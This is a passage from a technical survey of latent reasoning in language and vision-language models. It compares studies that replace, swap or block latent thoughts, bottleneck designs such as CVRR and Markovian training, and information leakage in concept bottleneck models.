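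Swapping resamples the latent thoughts while keeping all the positions, so it is a good test of content. However, the choice of tasks probably explains much of the result. The models had learned to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found them unnecessary. Many MMLU questions also require recalling a fact more than working through steps. The comparison with written reasoning may also be uneven, because a written solution to another question can name an answer option that the model then copies.

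Liang and Pan found much stronger evidence of intermediate steps, using CODI on a task designed to require them. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, starts with s₁ = x₁, and repeatedly computes

s(t) = s(t − 1) × x(t) + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 16, the remainder when 66 is divided by the modulus. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Restoring attention to any one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy, but restoring attention to only a marker did not.

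They also patched the states by changing x₂ and then restoring the original state at the first thought, which brought back about 80 percent of the correct answers. Restoring the original state at the marker before the thoughts could bring back all of them, so the model had largely computed the intermediate value before its first thought. The early thoughts then passed that value on to the answer. The last input, x₃, bypassed the thoughts. After a change to x₃, restoring the states at the thoughts recovered none of the correct answers, while restoring the state at the answer position recovered all of them.

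This model had only three layers, which probably limited how much of the calculation it could do in one pass. Even so, its step-by-step reasoning did not extend to long problems: with four or more multiplications, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. The step-by-step pattern also largely disappeared when they replaced the modulus, 50, with a prime number. Multiplication modulo 50 can erase information about earlier inputs, so the model has less to track. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible results. When the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero preserves all the information.

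Two studies can also get similar results and interpret them differently. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics. Its developers replaced or skipped its latent thoughts on problems it had solved with them. Random vectors of matching length reduced accuracy from 100 to 90.5 percent, skipping the thoughts reduced it to 81.0, and zeros reduced it to 33.3. The developers concluded that the latent step is necessary. If the random vectors serve as dummies, losing the content lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and losing the extra positions lowers it by another 9.5, so content mattered more than in the chess model. But accuracy on problems the model has already solved can only go down, so any disturbance that changes answers at random will look harmful.

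### Comparison with written reasoning

Ending latent thoughts early is a version of early answering, a test Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. They cut a model's written reasoning short and asked for its answer, to find out whether the model needed the rest.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested instead whether an error in the writing carries through to the answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the wrong step led to a wrong answer more often on tasks that the model found harder:

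| Task | Normal accuracy | Continuations with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Because the types of error differed between these tasks, Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change in GSM8K and in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The share of wrong answers rose about sixteenfold, to 64.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend with difficulty. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through and showed a weaker trend.

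The written steps therefore influence the answer more when the task is hard for the model. This doesn't show that the model needs them, just as the Sudoku experiment didn't show a need when false information changed the answers. The low figure for GSM8K also doesn't show that written reasoning is unnecessary there, because the model kept writing after the error and could redo the calculation in the later text.

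## Replacing latent thoughts in vision-language models

Developers of vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, usually specify what a latent thought should contain, whereas Coconut and CODI do not. They want the model to form an intermediate "image" before it answers. For example, if the model is asked about the colour of a cyclist's helmet in a street scene, it should first produce a few vectors that represent a close-up of the helmet.

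### Training thoughts to match a crop

A network called a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model reads along with the question. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026), Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues describe how four systems, LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR, learn to produce similar vectors themselves. Each training question comes with a helper image, usually a crop of the region that contains the answer. In LanteRn, the vision encoder converts the crop into vectors, and averaging reduces them to K target thoughts, z*₁ to z*_K. As in Coconut, the model feeds its own hidden states back between a start and an end marker, here for K steps (6 to 12 is typical). The loss is

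L = −(1/T) Σ log p(text token | earlier text, thoughts, input) + γ (1/K) Σ ℓ(ẑₖ, z*ₖ).

Here T is the number of text tokens, ẑₖ is the thought the model produced, ℓ measures its distance from the target, and γ is the weight of the second term. LVR takes its targets from an encoding of the whole picture, while Monet and ILVR take theirs from a teacher model with access to the helper image. A later stage, usually reinforcement learning (RL), drops the second term and trains only for good answers.

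As with Coconut's loss, neither term requires the answer to depend on the thoughts. The model can get the right words directly from the picture, and the second term only makes the thoughts resemble the crop. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, express this as a mutual information,

I(answer; thoughts | question, picture, earlier text),

which measures how much the thoughts reveal about the model's answer beyond what the rest of the input determines. It can be zero even if every thought matches its target perfectly.

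### A chain with two links

An intermediate image can contribute to the answer only if both links in this chain hold:

input → thoughts → answer.

If a model reasons through its latent thoughts, changing the picture or the question must change the thoughts, and changing the thoughts must change the answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these two links separately in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*.

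For the first link, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and ran Mirage, a system fine-tuned to plan routes around obstacles, on its own planning problems. For each system, they compared the thoughts at the same position across questions. The thoughts had high cosine similarity even when the questions came from different tasks, while the hidden states for words and pictures did not. The thoughts within one answer also grew more alike. LVR's were nearly identical from the second step, and Monet's from about the fifth.

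Thoughts can still carry information when their cosine similarity is high. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes them. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in LVR. Its average thoughts for different tasks in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, had a similarity of 0.991, but a linear probe identified the task from them 99.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that the thoughts don't capture even the type of task. But when Xiao and colleagues edited finer details of the pictures in ways that usually changed the right answer, such as recolouring an object, LVR's average thoughts moved by a cosine distance of less than 0.0005.

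To test the second link, Li and colleagues replaced every one of Monet's thoughts, on every question, with the same vector. Accuracy went from 82.7 to 83.3 percent on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, from 71.1 to 70.1 percent on HR-Bench-4K, and from 46.9 to 46.2 percent on MME-RealWorld-Lite. They tried four replacements on Mirage: a fixed vector, added noise, pure noise and vectors close to zero. After Mirage's first training stage, accuracy stayed between 64.0 and 65.0 percent, compared with 64.2 percent normally. After the second stage, accuracy was 77.0 percent normally and between 76.2 and 77.2 percent with the first three replacements. It was only 35.5 percent with vectors close to zero, because they made the model repeat itself. Testing only near-zero vectors would have been as misleading as using zeros was in the chess study.

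Li and colleagues contrast this with their own model, CapImagine, which describes the relevant region in words. When another model rewrote the description to support a wrong answer, CapImagine's accuracy on V* fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent. The comparison is uneven because the rewritten text supported a wrong answer, while the fixed vector given to Monet didn't favor any answer. Luo and colleagues made the same changes to latent thoughts and written reasoning in four systems, deleting them, swapping them with those from another question, or shuffling them. In most cases, changing the written reasoning lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than changing the latent thoughts did. Written reasoning therefore still seems to matter more, though probably by less than the drop in CapImagine's accuracy suggests.

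### Four replacements on four models

Viveiros and colleagues tested six trained versions of their four systems. They replaced the latent thoughts with an encoded crop from an unrelated picture, with zeros or with Gaussian noise, or removed them by putting the end marker straight after the start marker. The crop is the most realistic replacement because it resembles what the models learned to produce. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on BLINK, then on V*.

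| Model | Own thoughts | Unrelated crop | Zeros | Noise | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63, 63 | 59, 61 | 61, 65 | 62, 60 | 60, 46 |
| LVR | 68, 80 | 70, 81 | 76, 80 | 75, 81 | 73, 81 |
| LanteRn before RL | 65, 63 | 65, 63 | 62, 60 | 65, 64 | 65, 62 |
| LanteRn after RL | 65, 72 | 67, 71 | 66, 70 | 67, 70 | 65, 71 |
| Monet before RL | 60, 75 | 59, 77 | 50, 77 | 57, 76 | 57, 78 |
| Monet after RL | 63, 82 | 61, 79 | 64, 80 | 61, 80 | 60, 78 |

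For every model and benchmark, at least one replacement kept accuracy within 2 points of the normal score. LVR scored higher on BLINK with every replacement than with its own latent thoughts.

To test whether the models' own thoughts were too poor to help, Viveiros and colleagues replaced them with correct thoughts, encoded from the true helper images. They ran this test on VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the four systems. The models scored between 0 and 4 points higher with the correct thoughts than with their own. But in all six versions, at least one uninformative replacement did better than the correct thoughts or came within a point of them. LVR, for example, scored 77 percent with correct thoughts and 78 percent with none. The small gains therefore can't be attributed to the content of the correct thoughts.

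### What one harmless replacement rules out

Viveiros and colleagues argue that a model's latent thoughts aren't necessary for its accuracy if even one uninformative replacement leaves that accuracy about the same. This reasoning is sound for any ablation. It still holds if another replacement lowers accuracy, because vectors unfamiliar to the model can themselves cause errors.

Monet's results on GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about pictures, show why a replacement that does no harm deserves more weight than one that does. Before RL, the model scored 70.2 percent with its own thoughts, 69.8 with thoughts from an unrelated picture, 41.7 with noise, 33.8 with zeros and 33.1 with no thoughts. To score well, it needed vectors that resembled its own thoughts, but they didn't have to be about the right picture.

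The statistical evidence is weaker than the reasoning. V* has only 191 questions, so a 2-point difference is well within its sampling error. Comparing a model's own thoughts with the least harmful of four replacements also favours a null result, since chance will make at least one replacement look better than it is. Viveiros and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and benchmark and found none where the model's own thoughts were significantly better than every replacement. This was not an equivalence test, so small effects remain possible. Their VisCoT results are more convincing because that benchmark has 3,000 questions, which makes the margin of error about a quarter as large. On VisCoT, ILVR lost 2.9 points when its thoughts were replaced with zeros and 2.2 when they were removed, both significant drops, but gained 1.3 points when given thoughts from an unrelated picture.

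A replacement test also requires the model to produce latent thoughts. On GQA, ILVR produced them on only 1.1 percent of the questions, so replacing them could affect very few answers. Its score of 83.9 percent in every condition is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts are unnecessary.

Even a well-powered null result applies only to the contents of the thoughts. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the contents separately from the markers around them, using six trained versions of ILVR, Monet and their own model, MVH. Replacing the contents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. They then examined questions that a model answered correctly with its thoughts but incorrectly without the latent block. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, the two markers with nothing between them recovered 78 to 100 percent of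 these answers. Zeroing the markers sent some models into a loop. The block can thus improve answers even if its contents don't matter, perhaps because the markers act as a learned instruction to attend more closely to the picture.

Viveiros and colleagues also found this dependence on format. After RL, Monet sometimes stopped without answering when they altered its latent thoughts. They added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it finish, so that they wouldn't count a formatting failure as a visual one.

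The test also does not show that the model doesn't use its thoughts when they are present, because it could reach the same answer from the picture without them.

### Why the thoughts add so little

Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Everything in a crop is already in the picture, and the target thoughts are a compressed version of the crop, so the model gains little by learning to use them. To test this explanation, they trained new LanteRn models on three datasets, along with a baseline for each dataset that received dummy tokens in place of thoughts.

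The first dataset had questions about ordinary pictures, excluding those that another model could answer from the text alone. In the second, the researchers masked the relevant region of the picture but encoded the thoughts from the unmasked crop, so that only the thoughts contained the missing detail. The third had puzzles about shapes like Tetris pieces. The model saw a shape before and after a rotation, and had to choose which of four options showed another shape rotated the same way. The helper image showed the rotation.

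| Supplied in place of the model's own thoughts | Ordinary pictures | Region masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct thoughts | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Thoughts from an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Dummy tokens (baseline) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

On ordinary pictures, a model with correct thoughts did no better than one that had never had any. When the region was masked, correct thoughts raised the score by about 15 points. This result is the positive control that the earlier tests lacked. It shows that replacing thoughts can reveal dependence where it exists, and that nothing in LanteRn's design prevents the model from using its thoughts. The drop from 79 to 75 percent is probably due to detail lost when averaging compresses the crop.

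Masking is artificial because it makes the question hard to answer without the latent thoughts. The shape puzzles are closer to the use developers intend, since the picture contains everything needed and the thoughts supply a useful step. Correct thoughts raised accuracy to 86 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. But the size of the gain depends on how much of the puzzle the helper image already solves. In the sample that Viveiros and colleagues print, the helper image appears to show the third shape already rotated, so the model would only have to match it to an option. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a step it is given, but not that it can carry out the step itself.

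When the model had to produce its own thoughts for these puzzles, it scored 33 percent, about the same as the baseline with dummy tokens. Its answers followed correct thoughts when they were available, but it couldn't produce those thoughts from the picture.

### Collapse

To find out what goes wrong, Viveiros and colleagues tested the models on 300 VisCoT questions. For each set of thoughts a model produced, they ranked the correct sets for all 300 questions by similarity. The matching set ranked in the top ten for only 6 to 10 percent of questions, compared with 3 percent by chance. The models' thoughts were much closer to one another than to their targets. In LanteRn before RL, thoughts for different questions had an average similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.60 among the correct ones. For LVR, the figures were 0.85 and 0.22. Monet was an exception because its correct thoughts were also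 nearly identical, at 0.96.

Errors that build up from one thought to the next explain part of this collapse. When the researchers gave LVR the correct first five thoughts, the similarity of the sixth to its target rose from 0.449 to 0.493, which is still far off. The loss function may also contribute. A model that can't predict a target minimises the expected squared error by producing the average of the possible targets, and that average will be much the same for every question.

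Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the thoughts affect the answer. Guo and colleagues trained MVH's thoughts to cover the whole picture and to pick out the parts relevant to the question. The thoughts' similarity across questions averaged 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet, so they did respond to the input. Yet replacing their contents barely changed accuracy. Guo and colleagues also transferred thoughts between questions in all six versions they studied. The model gave the answer to the question the thoughts came from only 5 to 13 percent of the time, less often than random guessing among four options would. In another test, the researchers blanked the picture and inserted the thoughts MVH had formed from the original. Accuracy rose from 22.8 to 27.6 percent, compared with the normal 84.5, though few questions were suitable for this test. In MVH, then, the link from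 input to thoughts holds at least partly and the link from thoughts to answer fails, the reverse of the shape puzzles.

### Systems that respond to replacement

Several later systems train the model to depend on its thoughts. Luo and colleagues built AnchorSim, which compares the model's predictions with and without access to its thoughts during training and penalises the model if the two agree. A teacher that knows the right answer guides the reasoning. After training, they masked, swapped or shuffled the first block of thoughts and had the model regenerate everything after it. Between 29 and 37 percent of AnchorSim's answers changed, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points from 60 percent. In a version without this training, 15 to 17 percent of answers changed and accuracy didn't fall.

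AnchorSim is more sensitive partly because its training directly rewards sensitivity, and a model could satisfy the penalty by becoming erratic whenever its thoughts are missing. But average accuracy on nine benchmarks also rose from 59.7 to 62.4 percent, so the added dependence at least didn't come with worse performance.

In *Oddin*, Ko, Kim and Kang (2026) trained a model that answers by drawing a picture, such as the final state of a sliding puzzle. When they blocked the drawing step from attending to any of the latent blocks, accuracy fell close to zero on three of seven tasks, with 30 problems per task. But masking removes the positions as well as their contents, and the model had always been able to attend to the blocks while drawing. Replacing the blocks with ones from another problem would show whether their contents matter.

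Xiao and colleagues ran such a swap on their system, ReaLVR. Its training pulls each thought towards an encoding of the relevant region and away from encodings of other pictures. It gives more weight to thoughts that the correct answer attends to more than wrong answers do. For the swap, they used pairs of pictures that differed by one edit and had different right answers. They kept one picture in view and inserted all eight thoughts from the run on the other. The model then gave the other picture's answer 46.8 percentage points more often than when it received its own thoughts back. For LVR after RL, the increase was 5.8 points. Thoughts from an unrelated picture produced almost no increase in either model, so disruption alone can't explain the effect. This is strong evidence that ReaLVR's answers depend on the content of its thoughts, even when the picture in view contradicts them.

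ReaLVR depends on its thoughts much less than this suggests. When the same trained model had to answer without them, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 3.0 points. The two tests used different questions, but one would expect a gap this large if false thoughts can mislead the model while the picture makes up for missing ones. Park, Jung and Kang (2026) go further in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* and remove the routes from the picture to the answer that bypass the latent thoughts.

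## Closing every other route to the answer

In a bottleneck design, all information of one kind must pass through one chosen state to reach the answer. Take a vision-language model that gets everything about the picture from a state z and also reads the question q:

answer = f(z, q).

With z replaced by a constant, the answer can depend only on the question, so the model can't do better than the best possible guess from the question alone. If the intact model does better than that guess, it needs z to do so. This follows from the design, whatever the model has learned.

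The argument covers only the kind of information that the design restricts. If a model can work out the answers from the questions alone, it doesn't need z, even when every other route from the picture is closed. A researcher therefore also has to measure how well a model does without the picture.

### The information-bottleneck objective

Closing routes determines which way information travels, but not how much gets through. A state with thousands of numbers could hold a nearly complete copy of the picture. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, limits the amount. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, give the quantity to minimise as

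L = I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y),

where X is the input, Z the state and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The first term charges the state for every bit it holds about the input, the second credits it for every bit about the answer, and β sets the exchange rate.

Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the task is to say whether it is even.

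| What Z holds | I(X; Z) | I(Z; Y) | L at β = 2 | L at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only whether it is even | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best state holds exactly what the task requires when β is 2, but it is empty when β is 0.5 because the penalty for storing information then outweighs the benefit.

The objective doesn't prevent the network from bypassing Z. If the network can also compute the answer directly from X, it may never use Z, however well training has compressed Z.

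### Adding noise to a finished model

In 2020 Schulz and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers that had already finished training. They replaced an intermediate value r with

z = λr + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and spread as r. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. If r is normally distributed, the value passes on ½ log₂[1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²] bits, which is 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9 and half a bit at λ = 0.5. For each picture, they searched for the values of λ that preserved the classification while letting through as few bits as possible. Regions of the picture that end up with almost no bits were unnecessary for that classification.

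This is a gradual form of Gaussian replacement. The classifier's weights stay the same, so the result applies to the original model. But the method doesn't close routes around the noise. In a transformer, noise at one position leaves all the other positions readable, and if two states hold the same information, the search can fill either one with noise.

The designs below build the bottleneck into training instead, which changes the weights.

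### Hiding the picture with an attention mask

In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) add 16 new latent tokens after the question. These tokens start out the same for every picture and collect information as the layers process them. Unlike latent thoughts, they don't feed a state back into the model. In the first stage of training, an attention mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the picture, so visual information has to reach the answer through the latent tokens.

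The mask must also stop the question tokens from attending to the picture. Otherwise, they pick up visual information in one layer, and the answer tokens can read it from them in the next. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with and without this leak and tested both versions on choosing the box that best fits an object. Final accuracy was 77.9 percent with the leak and 83.6 percent without it.

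In the second stage, they remove the mask and continue training. The finished model can look at the picture directly, so the design no longer guarantees that it needs its latent tokens. Switching the mask back on for testing gives four conditions for the same weights:

| | Answer can attend to the picture | Picture hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Latent tokens present | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Latent tokens removed | 76.2% | 43.4% |

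Removing the latent tokens lowers accuracy by 27 points when the picture is hidden, to about the level of guessing, but by only 7 points when it is visible. The tokens hold a lot of visual information, but the finished model can get most of it elsewhere. The smaller drop is also less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 122 questions, so the drop would be only nine questions. There was also no condition with dummy tokens, so we can't tell whether the drop comes from losing the tokens' content or their positions.

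A control model trained with the latent tokens but never with the mask scored 79.5 percent with or without the tokens, and 43.4 percent when the mask hid the picture. Adding the tokens was therefore not enough to make the model put visual information in them, and it learned to do so in the masked stage.

*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes RIS, a system that forms five latent thoughts. In the last training phase, a mask hides both the picture and the question from the answer tokens, at first with a probability of 0.3 and eventually every time. When Cui and colleagues removed components one at a time, removing the mask changed accuracy the most. It also made the thoughts for different questions much more alike.

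RIS uses the mask during training but not when it answers real questions. The comparison shows that the mask improves training, but something that helps during training can become unnecessary afterwards, as the recommender system's latent steps did. Testing whether the trained RIS needs its thoughts would still require replacing them and checking whether its answers change.

### Deleting the picture before the answer

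Park and colleagues keep the other routes closed after training. Their system, Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning (CVRR), adapts Qwen2.5-VL-7B and answers in four steps:

1. Run the model on the picture and the question up to layer 21. By then, the vectors at the question's positions have absorbed much of the picture.
2. Run layer 21 three more times with a small trained adapter. Each pass lets the question vectors attend to the same, unchanged picture vectors, then averages the result with the previous question vectors.
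3. Delete the picture vectors and all keys and values computed with the picture.
4. Pass the final question vectors to the remaining layers, which produce the answer.

Answer tokens can also get visual information in the lower layers, where they would normally attend to cached keys and values that contain it. CVRR blocks this route by replacing that cache with one from a separate run on the question without the picture.

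To choose the layer where the repeated steps start, Park and colleagues took pairs of pictures that give different answers to the same question, swapped the picture vectors at each layer, and measured how far the model's preference moved. The effect began a sustained decline after layer 20, so they started the steps there, while the picture vectors still matter.

They also retrained six other latent reasoning systems with the same routes closed. The table gives accuracy on V*, the test of small details in large pictures.

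| System | Routes open | Retrained with routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| LVR | 81.2% | 35.6% |
| Monet | 79.1% | 36.1% |
| SkiLa | 77.5% | 38.7% |
| Laser | 77.5% | 37.2% |
| UniVLR | 82.7% | 37.7% |
| HyLaR | 75.9% | 39.8% |
| CVRR | – | 81.2% |

The original Qwen model scores 79.6 percent, but only 35.6 percent when its upper layers receive question vectors from a run without the picture. So with their other routes closed, the six systems did little better than a model without access to the picture. Their thoughts might still be able to carry the visual information, since Park and colleagues trained each system once with common settings, and the latent tokens in the previous design did learn to carry it.

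CVRR's advantage comes mainly from its starting point, the question vectors. The ablations show that these vectors already contain what the original model extracted from the picture. MMVP, the second test, has 150 pairs of similar pictures, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both pictures right.

| Version of CVRR | V* | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.2% | 52.7% |
| One repeated pass instead of three | 78.5% | 50.7% |
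| No repeated passes | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| Repeated passes that can't attend to the picture | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| Repeated passes without the trained adapter | 76.4% | 32.7% |
| Question vectors from a run without the picture | 37.2% | 2.0% |

An answer can depend on a state without depending on the reasoning that supposedly produced it. CVRR can't answer visual questions without its final question vectors, but on V* these vectors are nearly as good before any repeated pass. The three passes raise the number of correct answers by 11 out of 191. On MMVP they more than double the number of correct pairs, so the repeated computation clearly matters there. More passes don't always help, since a version that ran layer 21 six times in total scored 78.5 percent on V* and one that ran it eight times scored 80.1 percent.

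When Park and colleagues replaced the final state with noise, accuracy on V* fell from 81.2 to 35.6 percent. The design guarantees this loss of visual information, because the image can reach the answer only through that state. Using the final state from another example lowered accuracy to 14.0 percent, which is worse than having no picture, because that state supplies false information. Giving the model its original visual cache back raised accuracy with the noisy state to 44.5 percent, so the reopened route recovered part of the loss.

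The design doesn't guarantee that the repeated passes use the picture, so another experiment tested whether they do. The researchers combined question vectors from one picture with picture vectors from another. Correct picture vectors moved wrong question vectors towards the right answer, and wrong picture vectors moved correct question vectors away from it, by 14.8 percentage points in each direction. Blocking attention between the two sets of vectors removed nearly all of this influence.

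### Answering from the written reasoning alone

The required state can also be text. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to read a question, write a short piece of reasoning, and then answer with the question deleted. "Markovian" is the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The reward is

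ln P(answer | reasoning) − ln P₀(answer | reasoning₀),

where the second term comes from a frozen copy of the original model and its own reasoning. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 given the new reasoning and 0.2 given the old, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A further penalty keeps the reasoning close to text that the original model might have written.

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question while answering. They then damaged both models' reasoning by deleting words, changing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The last column is the Markovian model's drop in accuracy minus the other model's, averaged over types and amounts of damage.

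| Task | Before training | Answers from reasoning only | Also sees the question | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |

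Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. On every task except addition, the Markovian model was more sensitive to damage to its written reasoning than the model that could see the question. On addition, changing a fifth of the characters made about half of the correct answers wrong in both models. The model that could see the question depended on its written sums even though it could have gone back to the original numbers. A model can therefore need its written reasoning even when it has another way to reach the answer.

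Viteri and colleagues claim that the written reasoning is sufficient for the answer, but not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that contains it. Limiting the reasoning's length can't prevent this on question-answering tasks, because the answer is shorter than the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argue that the model can't solve hard problems while reading them, but this argument weakens as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

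### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the bird's species from the states that represent those concepts. A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it, and the prediction should change to match.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that these models don't restrict information as their name suggests. Training rewards a state for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so the state can pass extra information to the next layer, which researchers call leakage. For example, suppose any value above 2 means "black wings". The network could use 2.1 for one black-winged species and 2.9 for another. Its concept predictions would still be correct, but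 the next layer could identify the species from the exact value.

To measure it, Almudévar and colleagues choose a property n of the picture that isn't among the concepts c, and compute

leakage = [H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n),

where z is the set of concept states and H is uncertainty in bits. They estimate the two terms in the numerator by training one classifier to predict n from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and the states. If n has 2 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.8 remain given the concepts and 1.2 given the states as well, leakage is 0.6/2, or 30 percent.

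They also add a penalty that pulls each state towards a fixed value for its concept. For a yes-or-no concept the targets are 3 and −3, so the penalty discourages differences such as 2.1 versus 2.9. The table shows results for recognising an object's shape in MPI3D, a set of generated scenes, and for naming birds in CUB.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
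| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the concepts were other properties of the scene and carried little information about shape. Two further variants, which predict from yes-or-no versions of the concepts, scored only 24.2 percent. The standard model's 99.9 percent therefore can't have come from the concepts alone. Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the standard model's errors, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the extra information in its states.

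Galliamov and colleagues apply an information-bottleneck penalty to the concept states of several existing models. They report two leakage scores, one for extra information within single concept states and one for information spread across the whole set. On CUB, for one common type of model, the penalty lowered the first score from 4.7 to 2.0 and the second from 66.3 to 62.3. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 percent, whereas the strong penalty above had lowered it. One likely reason is that this penalty is milder and leaves most of the spread-out leakage in place. A tighter bottleneck can't fully explain the gain, because some models kept more information about the picture with the penalty than without it.

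Leakage grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. After Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the first score for the same type of model rose from 4.7 to 16.3 without the penalty and from 2.0 to 13.3 with it.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales can't reliably recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way.

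On this view, leakage is benign if the extra part of the state supplies what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a user's correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss for predicting the label with every concept set to its true value. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 additional values that it can use freely. It reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for a model without leakage. It also predicted the concepts about as well as that model and responded to corrections.

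The two models also gave weight to similar concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two versions of the model without leakage shared 4.5.

This is a strong argument for anyone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. It also shows that the leaky model uses its concepts, but not that its answers depend on them alone. The 500 extra values let information bypass the concepts, and they probably account for much of the 26-point gain. Comparing the five largest weights gives little information about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones.

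A leakage score that examines only the concept states has the opposite weakness. A model could keep those states free of leakage, predict the label directly from the picture, and score near zero, even though its concepts, while accurate, played no part in the answer. Something close to this happens in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with extra values can separate them cleanly from the concepts but still fail to respond to corrections after ordinary training.

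Test data with a known rule can help expose such models. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generate Sudoku boards for which the 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is correct. A board is valid only if all 27 are. If a model makes independent errors on 1 percent of the concepts and applies this rule to its yes-or-no predictions, it will reject

1 − 0.99²⁷ = 0.24

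of the valid boards. A model with that error rate that accepts nearly all of them must be using something else, such as its degree of confidence in each concept or a direct route from the picture.

### What the constrained model says about the original

Closing routes during training produces a different model, which may need a state that the original could do without, as the OR network needs a once b is closed. Success behind a bottleneck shows that the state can carry the information, but not that the original model relied on it. Nor does failure show that the original ignored the state. What the result supports depends on when the routes were closed:

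| Other routes closed | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| In training and in use | CVRR, Markovian training | This model needs the state for the restricted information |
| In training only | RIS | The mask affects what the model learns; need requires a separate test |
| In testing only | A mask on a finished model | How well these weights can answer through the state alone |

Closing the other routes only during a test leaves the model's original weights unchanged, but a low score may then partly reflect conditions the model wasn't trained on. The latent-token model was trained with the mask, so its score of 70.5 percent is a better estimate of what its tokens can support than the same test would give for most models.

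### Checking for hidden routes

A design guarantees that the answer needs the state only if every other route is closed. The simplest check is to replace the state with a constant or noise and compare the score with that of a model that never receives the restricted information. A clearly higher score with the replaced state means the information is reaching the answer by another route. CVRR passes this check on V*, where it scored 35.6 percent with noise, the same as without the picture.

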